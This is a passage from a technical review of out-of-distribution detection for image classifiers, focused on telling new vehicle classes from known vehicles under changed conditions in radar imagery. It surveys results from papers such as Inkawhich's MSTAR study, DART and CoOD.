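Every family of detector compared above can miss a new class that resembles a known one. Such a class is a near shift, a small departure from the training data that is hard to detect. A far shift is large and easy to detect. For a model trained on the T-72, a T-62 tank would be a near shift and a handwritten digit a far one. The terms also apply to changes in conditions. Moving the radar from 17° to 15° is a near shift, and moving it to 45° is a far one.

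Whether a shift is near or far depends on the features the network has learned, which in turn depend on the class list. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) gives an example from ICONIC-444, an image dataset that includes seven known classes of almonds. Blanched almonds are the only mostly white class, and new objects that share such a coarse attribute are harder to tell from known ones. The network can probably recognise blanched almonds by colour alone, so training does little to make it learn their other features, and it may then mistake other white objects for almonds.

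### What training discards

Training adjusts a classifier to separate its known classes. The classifier keeps the features that help and may discard the rest, including those that would distinguish a new class from a similar known one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* demonstrates the problem with a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. The network reached 95% accuracy, but its features for photographs of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network didn't need to learn the visible differences between cats and dogs, because fur or a face is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have both.

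*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers a proof of a related loss. Suppose all the training images come from one domain, such as chest X-rays. Recognising that an image is an X-ray would help to detect images that aren't X-rays, but it doesn't help to tell one disease from another. The proof assumes that training reaches the optimum of an "information bottleneck", an objective that keeps what predicts the label and removes everything else. At that optimum,

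$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

where x_d stands for the features that identify the domain, z for the network's representation of the image, and I for the information they share. Real networks may lose only part of this information, and the paper extends the proof to partial losses. If the argument carries over to radar, a classifier trained only on vehicle chips might not even notice that an image isn't a radar chip.

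A network trained on a broader task keeps more information, but not necessarily the information needed to detect a near shift. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) applied a Mahalanobis detector to features from DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled photographs. With images of colon tissue as the known data and a threshold that accepted 95% of them, the detector accepted only 0.35% of images from other domains but 100% of images from held-out tissue classes. With satellite images from EuroSAT as the known data, it accepted 65% of images from new classes, and with images of clothing, 63%. The features separated different kinds of images much better than they separated classes within one kind.

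The loss may happen late in the network. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) mapped the features of a related network, DINOv3, at successive layers, with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The known classes became more distinct with depth, but their overlap with unfamiliar images grew at the final layer. Subtracting each class's typical path through the layers left the near shifts mixed in with the known images, while parts of the far shifts stood apart. These two-dimensional maps don't measure detection, but they suggest that detectors that read only the last layer may start at a disadvantage.

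### Atypical, uncertain and new

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* draws the broader conclusion from such failures that detectors don't measure what users want to know, which is whether an object belongs to a class outside the list. A feature-distance detector measures whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and a confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which known label to give. The answers to these three questions often agree for a far shift, since a strange object often has strange features, but they can easily differ for a near shift.

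Uncertainty can be high for a known class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects of several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a cup on it, so a classifier's output is rightly uncertain. When only such photographs made up the acceptable group, AUROC against the new classes of ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. On radar, a half-hidden T-72 might be hard to tell from a T-62 even if the training data contain both.

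Uncertainty can also be low for a new class. Confidence-based detectors did no better than chance on photographs of striped textures, although "striped" is not an ImageNet class. Averaged across 14 networks, these detectors accepted over 60% of the images they should have flagged, at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images.

Feature distance can fail even when the network has kept the right information. A feature vector has hundreds of directions, and a new class may differ from the known classes in only a few of them. The others add noise to the distance. When researchers looked at the new images and chose the number of directions that separated them best, Mahalanobis AUROC improved by more than 10 points on average across four networks trained on ImageNet. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A designer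 who doesn't know what the new classes will look like can't choose the directions in advance.

The probability that the user wants is, by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{new}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{new}}(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{known}}(x)}$$

where π is the share of new classes in the traffic. Training on known classes can provide an estimate of p_known at best. It gives no information about p_new, so even a perfect density model of the known images can't supply this probability.

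The paper illustrates this in one dimension. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and new inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the known inputs flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and gets an AUROC of 85.5%. A very bad model, which places the known inputs far below 0, flags larger numbers more readily and gets 92.1%. If the new inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the perfect model would still get 85.5%, but the bad one would get 7.9%. Nothing in the known data shows which case will occur.

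### Why the paper calls the errors irreducible

To estimate how well any detector could do with a given set of features, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to use those features to tell known images from new ones. Ordinary detectors never get examples of the new images to train on. When the oracle couldn't fully separate the two groups on held-out images, the researchers counted the shortfall from an AUROC of 100% as irreducible error.

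The reasoning behind the term is simple. If a new image and a known one have the same feature vector h, every score computed from h is the same for both. Usually the two groups overlap only partly. Let δ be the largest gap that any rule based on h could achieve between the share of known images it accepts and the share of new images it accepts. Then for every such detector

$$\text{TPR}\le \text{FPR}+\delta,\qquad \text{AUROC}\le 1-\tfrac12(1-\delta)^2$$

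If δ is 0.3, a detector that passes 95% of known images must also pass at least 65% of the new ones, and its AUROC can't exceed 75.5%, whatever formula it uses to compute the score.

However, the error is irreducible only for those features. A network trained on more classes may keep what this one discarded, and earlier layers may still contain it. The oracle is also linear, so a score with a curved boundary could in principle do better. In the researchers' tests, larger networks and broader pretraining reduced the error, but very slowly. With the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2, the oracle still fell more than 5 points short on ImageNet-OOD, and the best detector did worse.

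They also tested several proposed fixes:

- Combining feature distance with confidence helped on some data sets and not on others. If the features overlap, both parts of the score miss the difference.
- Bayesian methods and groups of networks estimate how unsure the model is about its own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as the known data grow, whether or not new classes exist, and detection got worse as the researchers added training data.
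- An extra "anything else" class worked only for objects similar to its examples. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines.

These experiments support the claim that no current score reliably detects new classes. They don't show that the scores are useless, and the researchers note that such scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. An input's strangeness is evidence that it belongs to a new class, but that evidence is weaker the more similar the new class is to a known one.

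*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) complements the paper by identifying another cause of poor near-shift results, a mistake in how testers construct the test. On a set of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of only 32.6% for memos, which the test counted as new. But the model had trained on memos, and the detector had been fitted to data that included them, so it correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from training and refitted the detector, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

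A tester can check for this mistake by training a simple classifier on examples of both the known and new classes. If it separates them almost perfectly while the best detector stays below 65%, the "new" class may have been in the training data. Among 24 standard pairs of known and new image sets, only one triggered this warning, and Balachandran attributes that case to a hard pair of data sets. The mistake would be easy to make with MSTAR, because a tester who treats the T-72 as new must remove it from both the target classifier's training set and the images used to compute means, covariances and nearest neighbours.

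With the mistake removed, still no detector matched a classifier that had seen the new class, which scored between 87% and 100% over 19 corrected tests on seven data sets. Both the detectors and the classifier used measurements of how the network's output changes when parts of the network are switched off. Those measurements therefore still contained the information needed to separate the new class, and the difficulty was knowing which differences mattered. The result comes from a single-author preprint, but it agrees with the finding that the best feature directions depend on the new class.

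### Held-out vehicles in radar images

In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) tested near and far shifts on MSTAR at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The study examined whether a classifier could work with only a few labelled images per class and still detect unfamiliar inputs.

Inkawhich first trained a feature extractor on about 100,000 unlabelled radar chips from public collections. About 90% showed ships and none showed an MSTAR vehicle. The training method, SimCLR, makes two copies of each chip and randomly alters each copy, for instance by cropping it or adding noise. It then adjusts the network to bring the features of the two copies closer together and push those of different chips apart.

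With the extractor fixed, Inkawhich trained a small classifier on top of it. Each run used seven of the ten MSTAR types, chosen at random, as known classes and held out the other three. The classifier was trained on up to 25 chips per known type at 17° and tested on images at 15°. The published figures are averages over 250 runs.

There were two versions of the classifier. The basic one learned only from the labelled vehicles. The other also used outlier exposure, so it learned to be unsure about outside images too. For C known classes, the loss is

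$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_k(\tilde x)\Bigr]$$

where p_k is the softmax share of class k and λ was 0.5. The first term rewards a large share for the correct vehicle. The second is smallest when all shares are equal. With seven classes it is 1.95 for equal shares, but 3.96 if one class gets 94% and the others 1% each. The outliers were the same unlabelled chips, mostly ships, that had trained the extractor, so the method needed no extra data.

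The detector was softmax confidence, with all logits divided by 100 before the softmax. With 25 examples per class, the AUROCs were:

| Images to flag | Basic classifier | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Simulated vehicles, "medium" background | 61.2% | 93.6% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
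| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

None of these images appeared among the outliers in training. Outlier exposure raised AUROC by 78 points for noise but by only 2.3 for the held-out vehicles. This is likely because ships and noise barely affect the part of the feature space that contains the known vehicles. A held-out tank probably falls in that part, where the first term of the loss trains the classifier to be confident.

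The difference between 84.0% and 97.3% is larger in practice than it looks. If each group's scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that accepted 95% of known vehicles would also accept about 59% of the held-out vehicles, 14% of the simulated vehicles on roads and 2% of the noise chips.

The simulated images matched MSTAR's collection conditions, but the three sets differed in background. Vehicles on roads were easier to detect by 10 points than vehicles on grass, where most MSTAR vehicles stand. Part of the 97.3% may therefore be a response to the road.

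More labelled examples helped mainly with near shifts. As the number per class rose from 1 to 25, AUROC with outlier exposure rose from 56.0% to 84.0% for held-out vehicles, but only from 98.5% to 99.5% for noise. With one example of each vehicle, the classifier couldn't learn the details that distinguish similar vehicles.

The strangest result is the 21.3% for noise without outlier exposure. It means that a random noise chip scored as more familiar than a random known vehicle nearly four times in five. Inkawhich left this for later study. Dividing the logits by a large number τ may be part of the explanation, because the softmax is then approximately

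$$\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}\approx\frac1C\left(1+\frac{z_i-\bar z}{\tau}\right)$$

where z̄ is the average logit. The detector then ranks images by how far the largest logit exceeds the average. If noise produced features of unusually large magnitude, all the gaps between logits could grow, and with them the score. Nothing in the basic training prevents this, because the classifier never trains on such inputs. Outlier exposure does train it on unusual inputs, and the noise result reverses.

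### Known vehicles at 30° and new vehicles

Inkawhich's final experiment compared the scores of three groups under outlier exposure: known vehicles at 15°, known vehicles at 30°, and held-out vehicles at 15°. If the policy is to accept known classes in any conditions, the detector should accept the first two groups. The known vehicles at 15° mostly scored higher than the held-out ones. But the known vehicles at 30° scored about as low as the held-out vehicles, and the two distributions overlapped heavily, so a threshold that caught most of the held-out vehicles would also have flagged most of the known ones at 30°.

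The hardest comparison in the four-cell test is between a known vehicle at a new angle and a new vehicle at a familiar one. Many of the labels that detectors reject would have been right. In a separate test with four known types and 25 examples of each, the classifier with outlier exposure labelled 81.0% of the 30° images correctly.

Outlier exposure itself reduced accuracy only slightly at 30°, since the basic classifier scored 82.0%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found a much larger drop on photographs, where a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure lost more than 10% of its accuracy under covariate shift. One possible reason for the difference is that Inkawhich kept the feature extractor fixed, so outlier exposure could change only the small classifier on top.

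The study plots the score distributions but doesn't report an AUROC for their overlap. It also used very few labelled images, whereas the standard MSTAR training set has about 370 per type. Inkawhich expects the conflict to be worse when examples are scarce, so a classifier trained on the full set might separate the groups better.

### One threshold for three groups

An illustrative example with made-up scores shows why moving the threshold doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose familiarity scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and the means are 3.0 for known vehicles in familiar conditions, 1.2 for known vehicles in changed conditions and 1.0 for new vehicles. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a group with mean μ that passes a threshold t is

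$$P(s\ge t)=\Phi(\mu-t)$$

To keep 95% of the known vehicles in familiar conditions, the threshold must be 3.0 − 1.645 = 1.355. It rejects Φ(0.155) = 56% of the known vehicles in changed conditions and only Φ(0.355) = 64% of the new ones. To keep 80% of the known vehicles in changed conditions, the threshold has to fall to 0.358, and 74% of new vehicles then pass. A designer who instead wants to catch 95% of new vehicles has to raise it to 2.645:

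| Threshold | Known, familiar conditions: pass | Known, changed conditions: pass | New class: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.645 | 64% | 7% | 5% |
| 1.355 | 95% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.358 | 99.6% | 80% | 74% |

The difference between two independent scores with variance 1 has variance 2, so the AUROC for two groups with means μ_a and μ_b is

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

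The detector scores 92% at separating known vehicles in familiar conditions from new vehicles, but 56% when the known vehicles appear in changed conditions. Reporting only the 92% would hide that the detector can hardly tell a new vehicle from a known one in changed conditions.

An alarm from this detector also gives little information about its cause. At a threshold of 1.355, a new vehicle is only 1.14 times as likely to set off the alarm as a known vehicle in changed conditions. If known vehicles in changed conditions are ten times as common as new vehicles, most alarms will come from known vehicles.

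### Radar tests since 2023

Researchers had worked on unlisted classes in radar images before Inkawhich's study. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) lists earlier attempts on MSTAR, including support vector machines with calibrated probabilities and a classifier that adds new categories as they appear.

The closest recent counterpart uses ships. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, held out cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers one at a time. They took features from six large pretrained networks, kept those networks fixed, and trained a small classifier on the two remaining classes. They did this on FUSARShip, with a resolution of about 1.5 m, and on OpenSARShip, at about 20 m. The table gives the AUROC of the best of the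 six networks for each score:

| Held-out class | Data | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest class average | Distance to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | FUSARShip | 62.9% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Fishing | FUSARShip | 42.1% | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| Tanker | FUSARShip | 42.5% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| Cargo | OpenSARShip | 45.8% | 57.9% | 55.6% |
| Fishing | OpenSARShip | 75.0% | 82.9% | 83.7% |
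| Tanker | OpenSARShip | 58.4% | 48.0% | 48.7% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because picking the best network for each cell requires knowing the test results. In three of the six cases, softmax confidence was worse than chance with every network. A fourth score, which measures how much the output varies when random parts of the classifier are switched off, stayed between 49% and 52%.

No score was best in every case. Feature distance detected tankers well at 1.5 m resolution but did no better than chance at 20 m, where a tanker and a cargo ship may look much the same. The sensors and the numbers of ships also differ, so resolution may not be the only cause. In the two cases where feature distance worked well, distance to the overall average did about as well as distance to the nearest class. The held-out ships may have been far from all the training images, which would make them a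 far shift for those networks.

High accuracy on known classes did not guarantee good detection. When fishing vessels were held out of FUSARShip, the best classifier labelled 97.7% of the known ships correctly, but no score exceeded 66.3% at detecting the fishing vessels. Awais and colleagues suggest that a new class can lie close to the known classes in feature space even when the known classes are well separated.

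They also tested transfer between the two data sets, which changes the sensor but not the classes. One network trained on OpenSARShip labelled 99.76% of the FUSARShip cargo ships correctly but none of the tankers or fishing vessels. They did not measure whether a known ship from the other data set scored higher or lower than a held-out one, so the conflict in Inkawhich's final experiment remains untested on ships.

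Shaya's experiments on ATRNet-STAR suggest that a large change of angle can make a known vehicle behave like a new one. When a vehicle type had no training images at the test angle, the networks assigned it the label of a type that did in 26.4% of cases if the nearest training angle was 15° away, and in 68.7% if it was 30° away. The correct label was still available, but at the larger gap the networks more often assigned another type's label, as they would have to for a new type.

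Better radar features might help with near shifts. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025), later work from the same laboratory as Inkawhich's, compares feature extractors on the 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR. With 25 labelled images per type, matching each test image to its nearest labelled neighbour gave 10.9% accuracy with ordinary DINOv2 features and 54.3% with the best of the laboratory's own versions. Features that separate similar vehicles before any classifier has trained on them may retain differences that a classifier would discard. But classification accuracy doesn't measure detection, as the fishing vessels show, so someone would still have to hold out some vehicle types and test whether a detector using these features flags them.

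### Current results on photographs

Fine-grained tests on photographs are closer to the problem of telling one tank from another, because all the classes in each test belong to the same broad category. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained networks on some bird species, aircraft models and car models, and used others as new classes. Each set of new classes has an easy half and a hard half, and those in the hard half are more similar to the known classes.

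They worked with training methods that pull images of each class into a compact cluster and keep the clusters apart, so that new classes have room to fall between them. Their addition adjusts label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Images that the network already separates clearly get more smoothing, and ambiguous ones get less, so that training pulls the ambiguous ones harder towards their own cluster. The table compares ordinary training and softmax confidence with the best AUROC from any combination of training method and score:

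| Data | Easy: ordinary | Easy: best | Hard: ordinary | Hard: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73.2% | 83.2% | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| Aircraft | 76.9% | 87.0% | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| Cars | 87.5% | 91.0% | 79.5% | 81.6% |

The better methods gained 10 points on easy birds and aircraft, but only 4.2 on hard birds and 2.9 on hard aircraft. For the strongest training method with softmax confidence, the new form of smoothing changed the hard results by less than half a point. The networks classified known car models with up to 93.3% accuracy, yet when a hard new car was paired at random with a known one, the new car scored as more familiar nearly one time in five.

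Some near-shift errors come from the class list. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* examined SSB-Hard images that its detector wrongly accepted, and found that it had labeled cruise liners as ocean liners and hot air balloons as balloons. A user might well accept those labels too, in which case the errors don't matter.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) removes much of this doubt because its photographs of new classes come from the same source as the known images. It searched ImageNet's own validation set for mislabelled photographs that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. It checked each one against the most plausible known classes, using human judgment, image search and a vision-language model. The final set has 655 photographs of 522 new classes.

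One study combined eight networks with 21 detectors. At a threshold that passes 95% of known images, every combination also passed at least 51% of the new ones. With the best detector chosen separately for each test set, the result on the new images was 16.8 points worse than on the hardest of 14 earlier sets. Eight vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names, did no better. The best practical method for these models added names of similar classes that a language model had suggested for each known class, and it still passed 51.3% of the new images.

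## Ways to separate the two kinds at run time

A known vehicle at 30° and a new vehicle at 15° can get the same familiarity score, and then no threshold on that score can separate them. The system needs extra information, which can come from more varied training images, unlabelled images taken in the field, or other images in the same batch. It can also come from parts of the object, several separate scores, or what a large pretrained network has learned about objects outside the class list.

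### Training on more varied conditions

The most direct remedy is to train the network on images of known vehicles in the conditions where it will be used. Designers collect or simulate these images and keep the same class labels. If this works, a T-72 at 30° produces nearly the same features as one at 17° and scores as more familiar than a HMMWV.

The designers have to predict the conditions and get images of every class under each one. When Shaya supplied 60° images for only 30 of 40 vehicle types, his networks associated the steep angle with those 30.

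Artificial distortions are cheaper, but their benefit is limited. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a network trained with AugMix distortions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When they applied strong noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to images of both known and new classes, the AUROC of softmax confidence still fell from 75.3% to 61.6%. For radar, ordinary image distortions are an even poorer substitute. Rotating a chip doesn't show what the vehicle would look like at another heading, because different surfaces would face the radar.

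### When tolerance hides a new class

A network that has learned to ignore a change will also ignore it when a new class causes it. Let g be a change such as adding fuel drums, and suppose training has made the features the same with and without it:

$$h(g(x))=h(x)$$

If a new vehicle looks like a T-72 with drums, it has the same features as a plain T-72, and every score computed from those features is also the same.

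Usually the overlap is only partial. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network has two feature directions, each with variance 1 within a group, and only the first depends on the viewing angle. Known vehicles average (0, 0) at 15° and (3, 0) at 30°, while a new vehicle at 15° averages (2.5, 1). The new vehicle is 2.7 units from the known average at 15° and the known vehicle at 30° is 3 units away, so a distance score wrongly rates the known vehicle as more novel. If training on 30° images removes the first direction, the distances become 1 for the new vehicle and 0 for the known one, which is the right order. But the best achievable AUROC for the new vehicle against known vehicles at 15° then falls from Φ(2.69/√2) = 97% to Φ(1/√2) = 76%.

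Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in general terms in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If a model is invariant to the features responsible for a shift, a detector that looks at only one of its representations will confuse some kinds of unfamiliar input. They also cite theoretical results that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general without assumptions about how those inputs relate to the known ones. The information-bottleneck proof in *Domain Feature Collapse* covers an extreme case, in which training removes everything that doesn't help to predict the label. But these results don't show how much tolerance a designer can safely build into a particular network.

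That has to be measured, and the four-cell test can do it. The tester runs it before and after retraining, and checks whether known vehicles at 30° have become more familiar and whether the T-72 at 15° has too. Training on different weather seems safer than training on different configurations, because added parts also distinguish one vehicle from another.

### Learning from unlabelled field images

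A deployed sensor collects many images that nobody has labelled. Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment*, proposed using them to improve detectors for remote sensing. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) developed a related method, SCONE, in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. It treats the field images as a mixture of three groups:

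$$p_{\text{field}}=(1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,p_{\text{known}}+\pi_c\,p_{\text{changed}}+\pi_s\,p_{\text{new}}$$

Here π_c is the share of field images that show known classes in changed conditions, and π_s is the share that show new classes. The field images don't have to be labelled by group. An image is accepted if its familiarity score s is above zero. Training aims to reject as many field images as possible, provided that the network still classifies the labelled training images well and nearly all of those images score above a positive margin m.

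The margin is meant to protect known classes in changed conditions. Suppose blur lowers the score by 2. Without a margin, a training image could score 0.5, and its blurred version would fall to −1.5 and be rejected. With a margin of 3, training images score at least 3, so their blurred versions still score at least 1. The margin doesn't protect new classes as long as they are further from the training images than the blurred images are.

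That last condition is doubtful for target images. In Inkawhich's radar experiment, known vehicles at 30° scored about as low as held-out vehicles, so a margin could pull both groups in or leave both out. The field images also have to contain the kinds of new object that will turn up later. A network that has learned to reject the trucks on one road may not reject a different armoured vehicle next month. Outlier exposure has the same limit. The method also changes the network, so someone has to retest its accuracy after each update.

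### Tracking a shift that affects a whole batch

The dual-prototype method of Lee and colleagues, which they call DART, leaves the network unchanged and needs no training images at run time. It assumes that known and new objects arrive together in batches and that the same change in conditions affects both. It keeps two prototypes, which are average feature vectors, one for known objects and one for new ones:

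1. On the first batch, compute softmax confidence for every image. Otsu's method, which finds the cut that best separates a set of numbers into two groups, divides the batch into a confident half and a doubtful half, not necessarily of equal size.
2. Average the features of each group to get the two prototypes. Do this separately at several layers of the network.
3. For each later image, measure the distance d_K to the known prototype and d_N to the new one, and compute the score below.
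4. Divide the batch by this score, discard images unusually far from their prototype, and average the rest. Each prototype then moves 20% of the way towards its new average.
5. Average the scores from all the layers. Every tenth batch, check against softmax confidence whether the two prototypes have changed places, and swap them if they have.

$$s_{\text{DART}}=\frac{d_N}{d_K+d_N}$$

The score is near 1 for an image close to the known prototype and near 0 for one close to the new prototype. If fog shifts every feature vector by the same amount v, the prototypes soon shift by v too, and the distances return to their earlier values. A Mahalanobis detector doesn't correct for the shift, because its class averages are computed from the training images and then stay fixed.

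Lee and colleagues tested DART on ImageNet photographs and five sets of new classes, applying 15 distortions at full strength to both known and new images. Each batch had 100 known and 100 new images. DART's average AUROC was 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for the best of the other methods, 72.8% for softmax confidence and 30.3% for ViM. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, DART also accepted 19.2% of the new ones, while the runner-up accepted 59.3%. DART's advantage nearly vanished on ImageNet-O, the hardest of the five sets, where its AUROC was 66.6% and the next method's was 65.8%. On CIFAR-100, a method that stores features of the training images had a higher AUROC than DART, 83.6% against 77.7%.

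#### Unequal shifts

The known and new images in each test batch had the same distortion, so the tests don't cover a known vehicle at 30° next to a new one at 15°. In an appendix experiment closer to this case, the known images had distortion of strength 5 and the new ones strength 1, and the AUROC was 0.29%.

An AUROC that close to zero means that DART separated the two groups almost perfectly but swapped their labels. Lee and colleagues suspect that the heavily distorted known images got lower softmax confidence than the mildly distorted new ones. The first division of the batch would then be backwards, and the later check wouldn't correct it because it also relies on softmax confidence. They think known and new images are unlikely to differ in this way when they all come from the same surroundings. With different types of distortion at equal strength, the AUROCs were above 90%.

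On a single radar flight, the band, polarisation and depression angle are much the same for every vehicle, but heading, turret position, fuel drums and concealment vary. If several half-hidden T-72s appear alongside HMMWVs parked in the open, the known class has the stronger shift, as in the arrangement that reversed the labels. The flight record wouldn't show this either, although a monitor that reads sensor metadata could detect a change in depression angle.

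#### When only a few chips arrive

DART also needs enough new objects to form a prototype. With undistorted ImageNet photographs as known images and plants and animals from iNaturalist as new ones, AUROC was 96.5% when half of each batch was new, 93.9% when a fifth was, and 70.3% when a tenth was. Starting with five balanced batches and moving the prototypes more slowly raised AUROC to 96.2% when a tenth of the images were new, and kept it at 89.2% when 1% were. But five balanced batches of 200 contain 500 images of new classes, and a user may not see that many new vehicles in a year. A user without labels also can't tell whether the batches are balanced.

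Otsu's method always returns a threshold, even when a batch contains no new objects, so it could split a column of known vehicles into tanks and trucks and treat one group as new.

When images arrive one at a time, DART can't start at all, because one image can't form two groups. Lee and colleagues therefore gave it a small start-up set, half known and half new, and afterwards updated only the nearer prototype after each image. The table gives AUROC on undistorted photographs for each set of new classes:

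| Start-up images | ImageNet-O | Places | SUN | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.5% | 51.8% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 81.6% |
| 20 | 92.1% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 93.7% | 90.4% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 76.1% | 86.8% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| None, but batches of 200 | 99.8% | 96.3% | 90.9% | 95.3% | 98.4% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that 20 images are enough for most of these sets. Places is a clear exception, since even 200 start-up images left it 20 points below the batch result. A radar scene with a dozen vehicles, one of them new, would provide even less start-up data.

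The new objects also have to resemble one another. AUROC stayed above 91% when each batch mixed two sets of new classes, but fell to 68.1% when it mixed all five. DART therefore suits a steady stream of images, such as video from a camera over a busy road, better than a single pass over a few vehicles. It adds little overhead, storing about 0.04 megabytes and increasing the network's computation by 0.02%.

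### Comparing the parts of an object

In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) look for the difference in parts of the object instead of in the whole image. They describe a "sensitivity-robustness dilemma" in which a score for the whole image averages away small differences, while a score for each small patch reacts to noise.

Averaging over a part of the object might be a good compromise between averaging over the whole image and using a single patch. Suppose an image has 196 patches with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and a new object differs from a known one by δ in the 16 patches that show its turret. The average over the whole image changes by 16δ/196, with noise σ/14, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.1δ/σ. The ratio is δ/σ for a single turret patch and 4δ/σ for the average over the turret.

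The method, CoOD, uses CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions, and doesn't retrain it:

1. A language model lists a few visible parts for each known class. For a cannon, the list is barrel, wheels, carriage and breech.
2. CLIP locates each part in the image, and the system blurs everything else.
3. The first score measures how well the image fits a class and how well its parts fit their names.
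4. The second score compares the arrangement of the parts with reference images of the class. The system finds the shift, rotation and stretch that best line up the two images, and measures what still doesn't match.
5. A weighted sum of the two scores gives the familiarity of the image.

Step 4 allows for rotation and stretching, so a moderate change of viewpoint should lower the score less than a missing or misplaced part does. On bird photographs, with some species treated as known classes and others as new, CoOD reached 95.2%, compared with 77.5% for maximum logit on the same CLIP network.

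The test with covariate shift is closer to the hard comparison in the four-cell test. The images of known classes came from 314 ImageNet classes and included drawings, other renditions, photographs chosen because classifiers had mislabelled them, and a newly collected set. The images of new classes were ordinary photographs from the other 686 ImageNet classes. CoOD had an AUROC of 79.6%, compared with 64.7% for ViM and 66.3% for softmax confidence over CLIP's matches with class names.

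Its false positive rate, the share of new-class images it accepted when it accepted 95% of known-class ones, was 58.1%. Given 1,000 known-class and 100 new-class images, the system would accept about 58 of the new ones and give each a known label. It would reject the other 42 along with 50 known-class images, so more than half of the rejected images would be from known classes. ViM would accept 80 of the new images.

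The improvement also makes processing slower. CoOD processes about one image per second on a desktop graphics card, compared with 89 for the simple CLIP score. A faster version that skips the search for parts processes 85, but its AUROC in the covariate-shift test is only 68.3%.

Such a system could find parts such as the hull, tracks, turret and gun on a tank seen from nearby in daylight. At several kilometres, an infrared image may have too few pixels to distinguish them. Even for birds, dividing the object into 12 parts gave slightly worse results than using four, which Liu, Chang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited ability to represent very small parts. The system might also flag a known tank as wrongly assembled when its turret is turned, because no single rotation lines up both the hull and the gun.

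In a radar image at 30 cm resolution, a T-72 covers roughly 23 by 12 pixels, and its brightest points often come from corners instead of recognisable parts, so describing parts in words helps little. One version of CoOD forms unnamed parts by grouping similar image regions, and it lost only 2 to 3 points on the bird images. A radar version could perhaps use the positions and strengths of bright points, as Bhanu and Jones did, since these largely persisted when a turret turned.

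### Reporting the type of shift

All the methods so far produce a single number. A T-72 at 45° and a HMMWV at 17° might lie in different directions from the training images but at the same distance, so distance alone wouldn't distinguish them.

Jaziri and colleagues prove a general version of this for any single score that gives many different images the same value. For example, suppose images A and B both score 1, images C and D both score 2, and each makes up a quarter of the training distribution. One shift could raise A's share to 35% and lower B's to 15%, while another does the opposite. Half of all images still score 1 under both shifts, so no test on the score can distinguish either shift from the training distribution or from the other shift.

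The result shows that such shifts exist, but not that tanks and trucks produce them. The same construction works for a list of scores, as long as different images can have identical lists. Extra scores make confusion rarer but don't rule it out.

Their method, DISC, produces such a list with a diffusion model:

1. Train the diffusion model on known images only.
2. Add noise to a test image at several strengths, and let the model remove it each time.
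3. At each strength, compare the noisy image with the cleaned one in several ways. The measures include pixel error, local structure, similarity in another network's features, texture and the balance of fine and coarse detail.
4. Combine all the results into one long vector.
5. Train a small classifier to name the type of shift from this vector, using examples of each type, or group the vectors without labels.

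The texture and detail measures use fixed formulas instead of learned features. Jaziri and colleagues include them to cover changes that a trained network might have learned to ignore.

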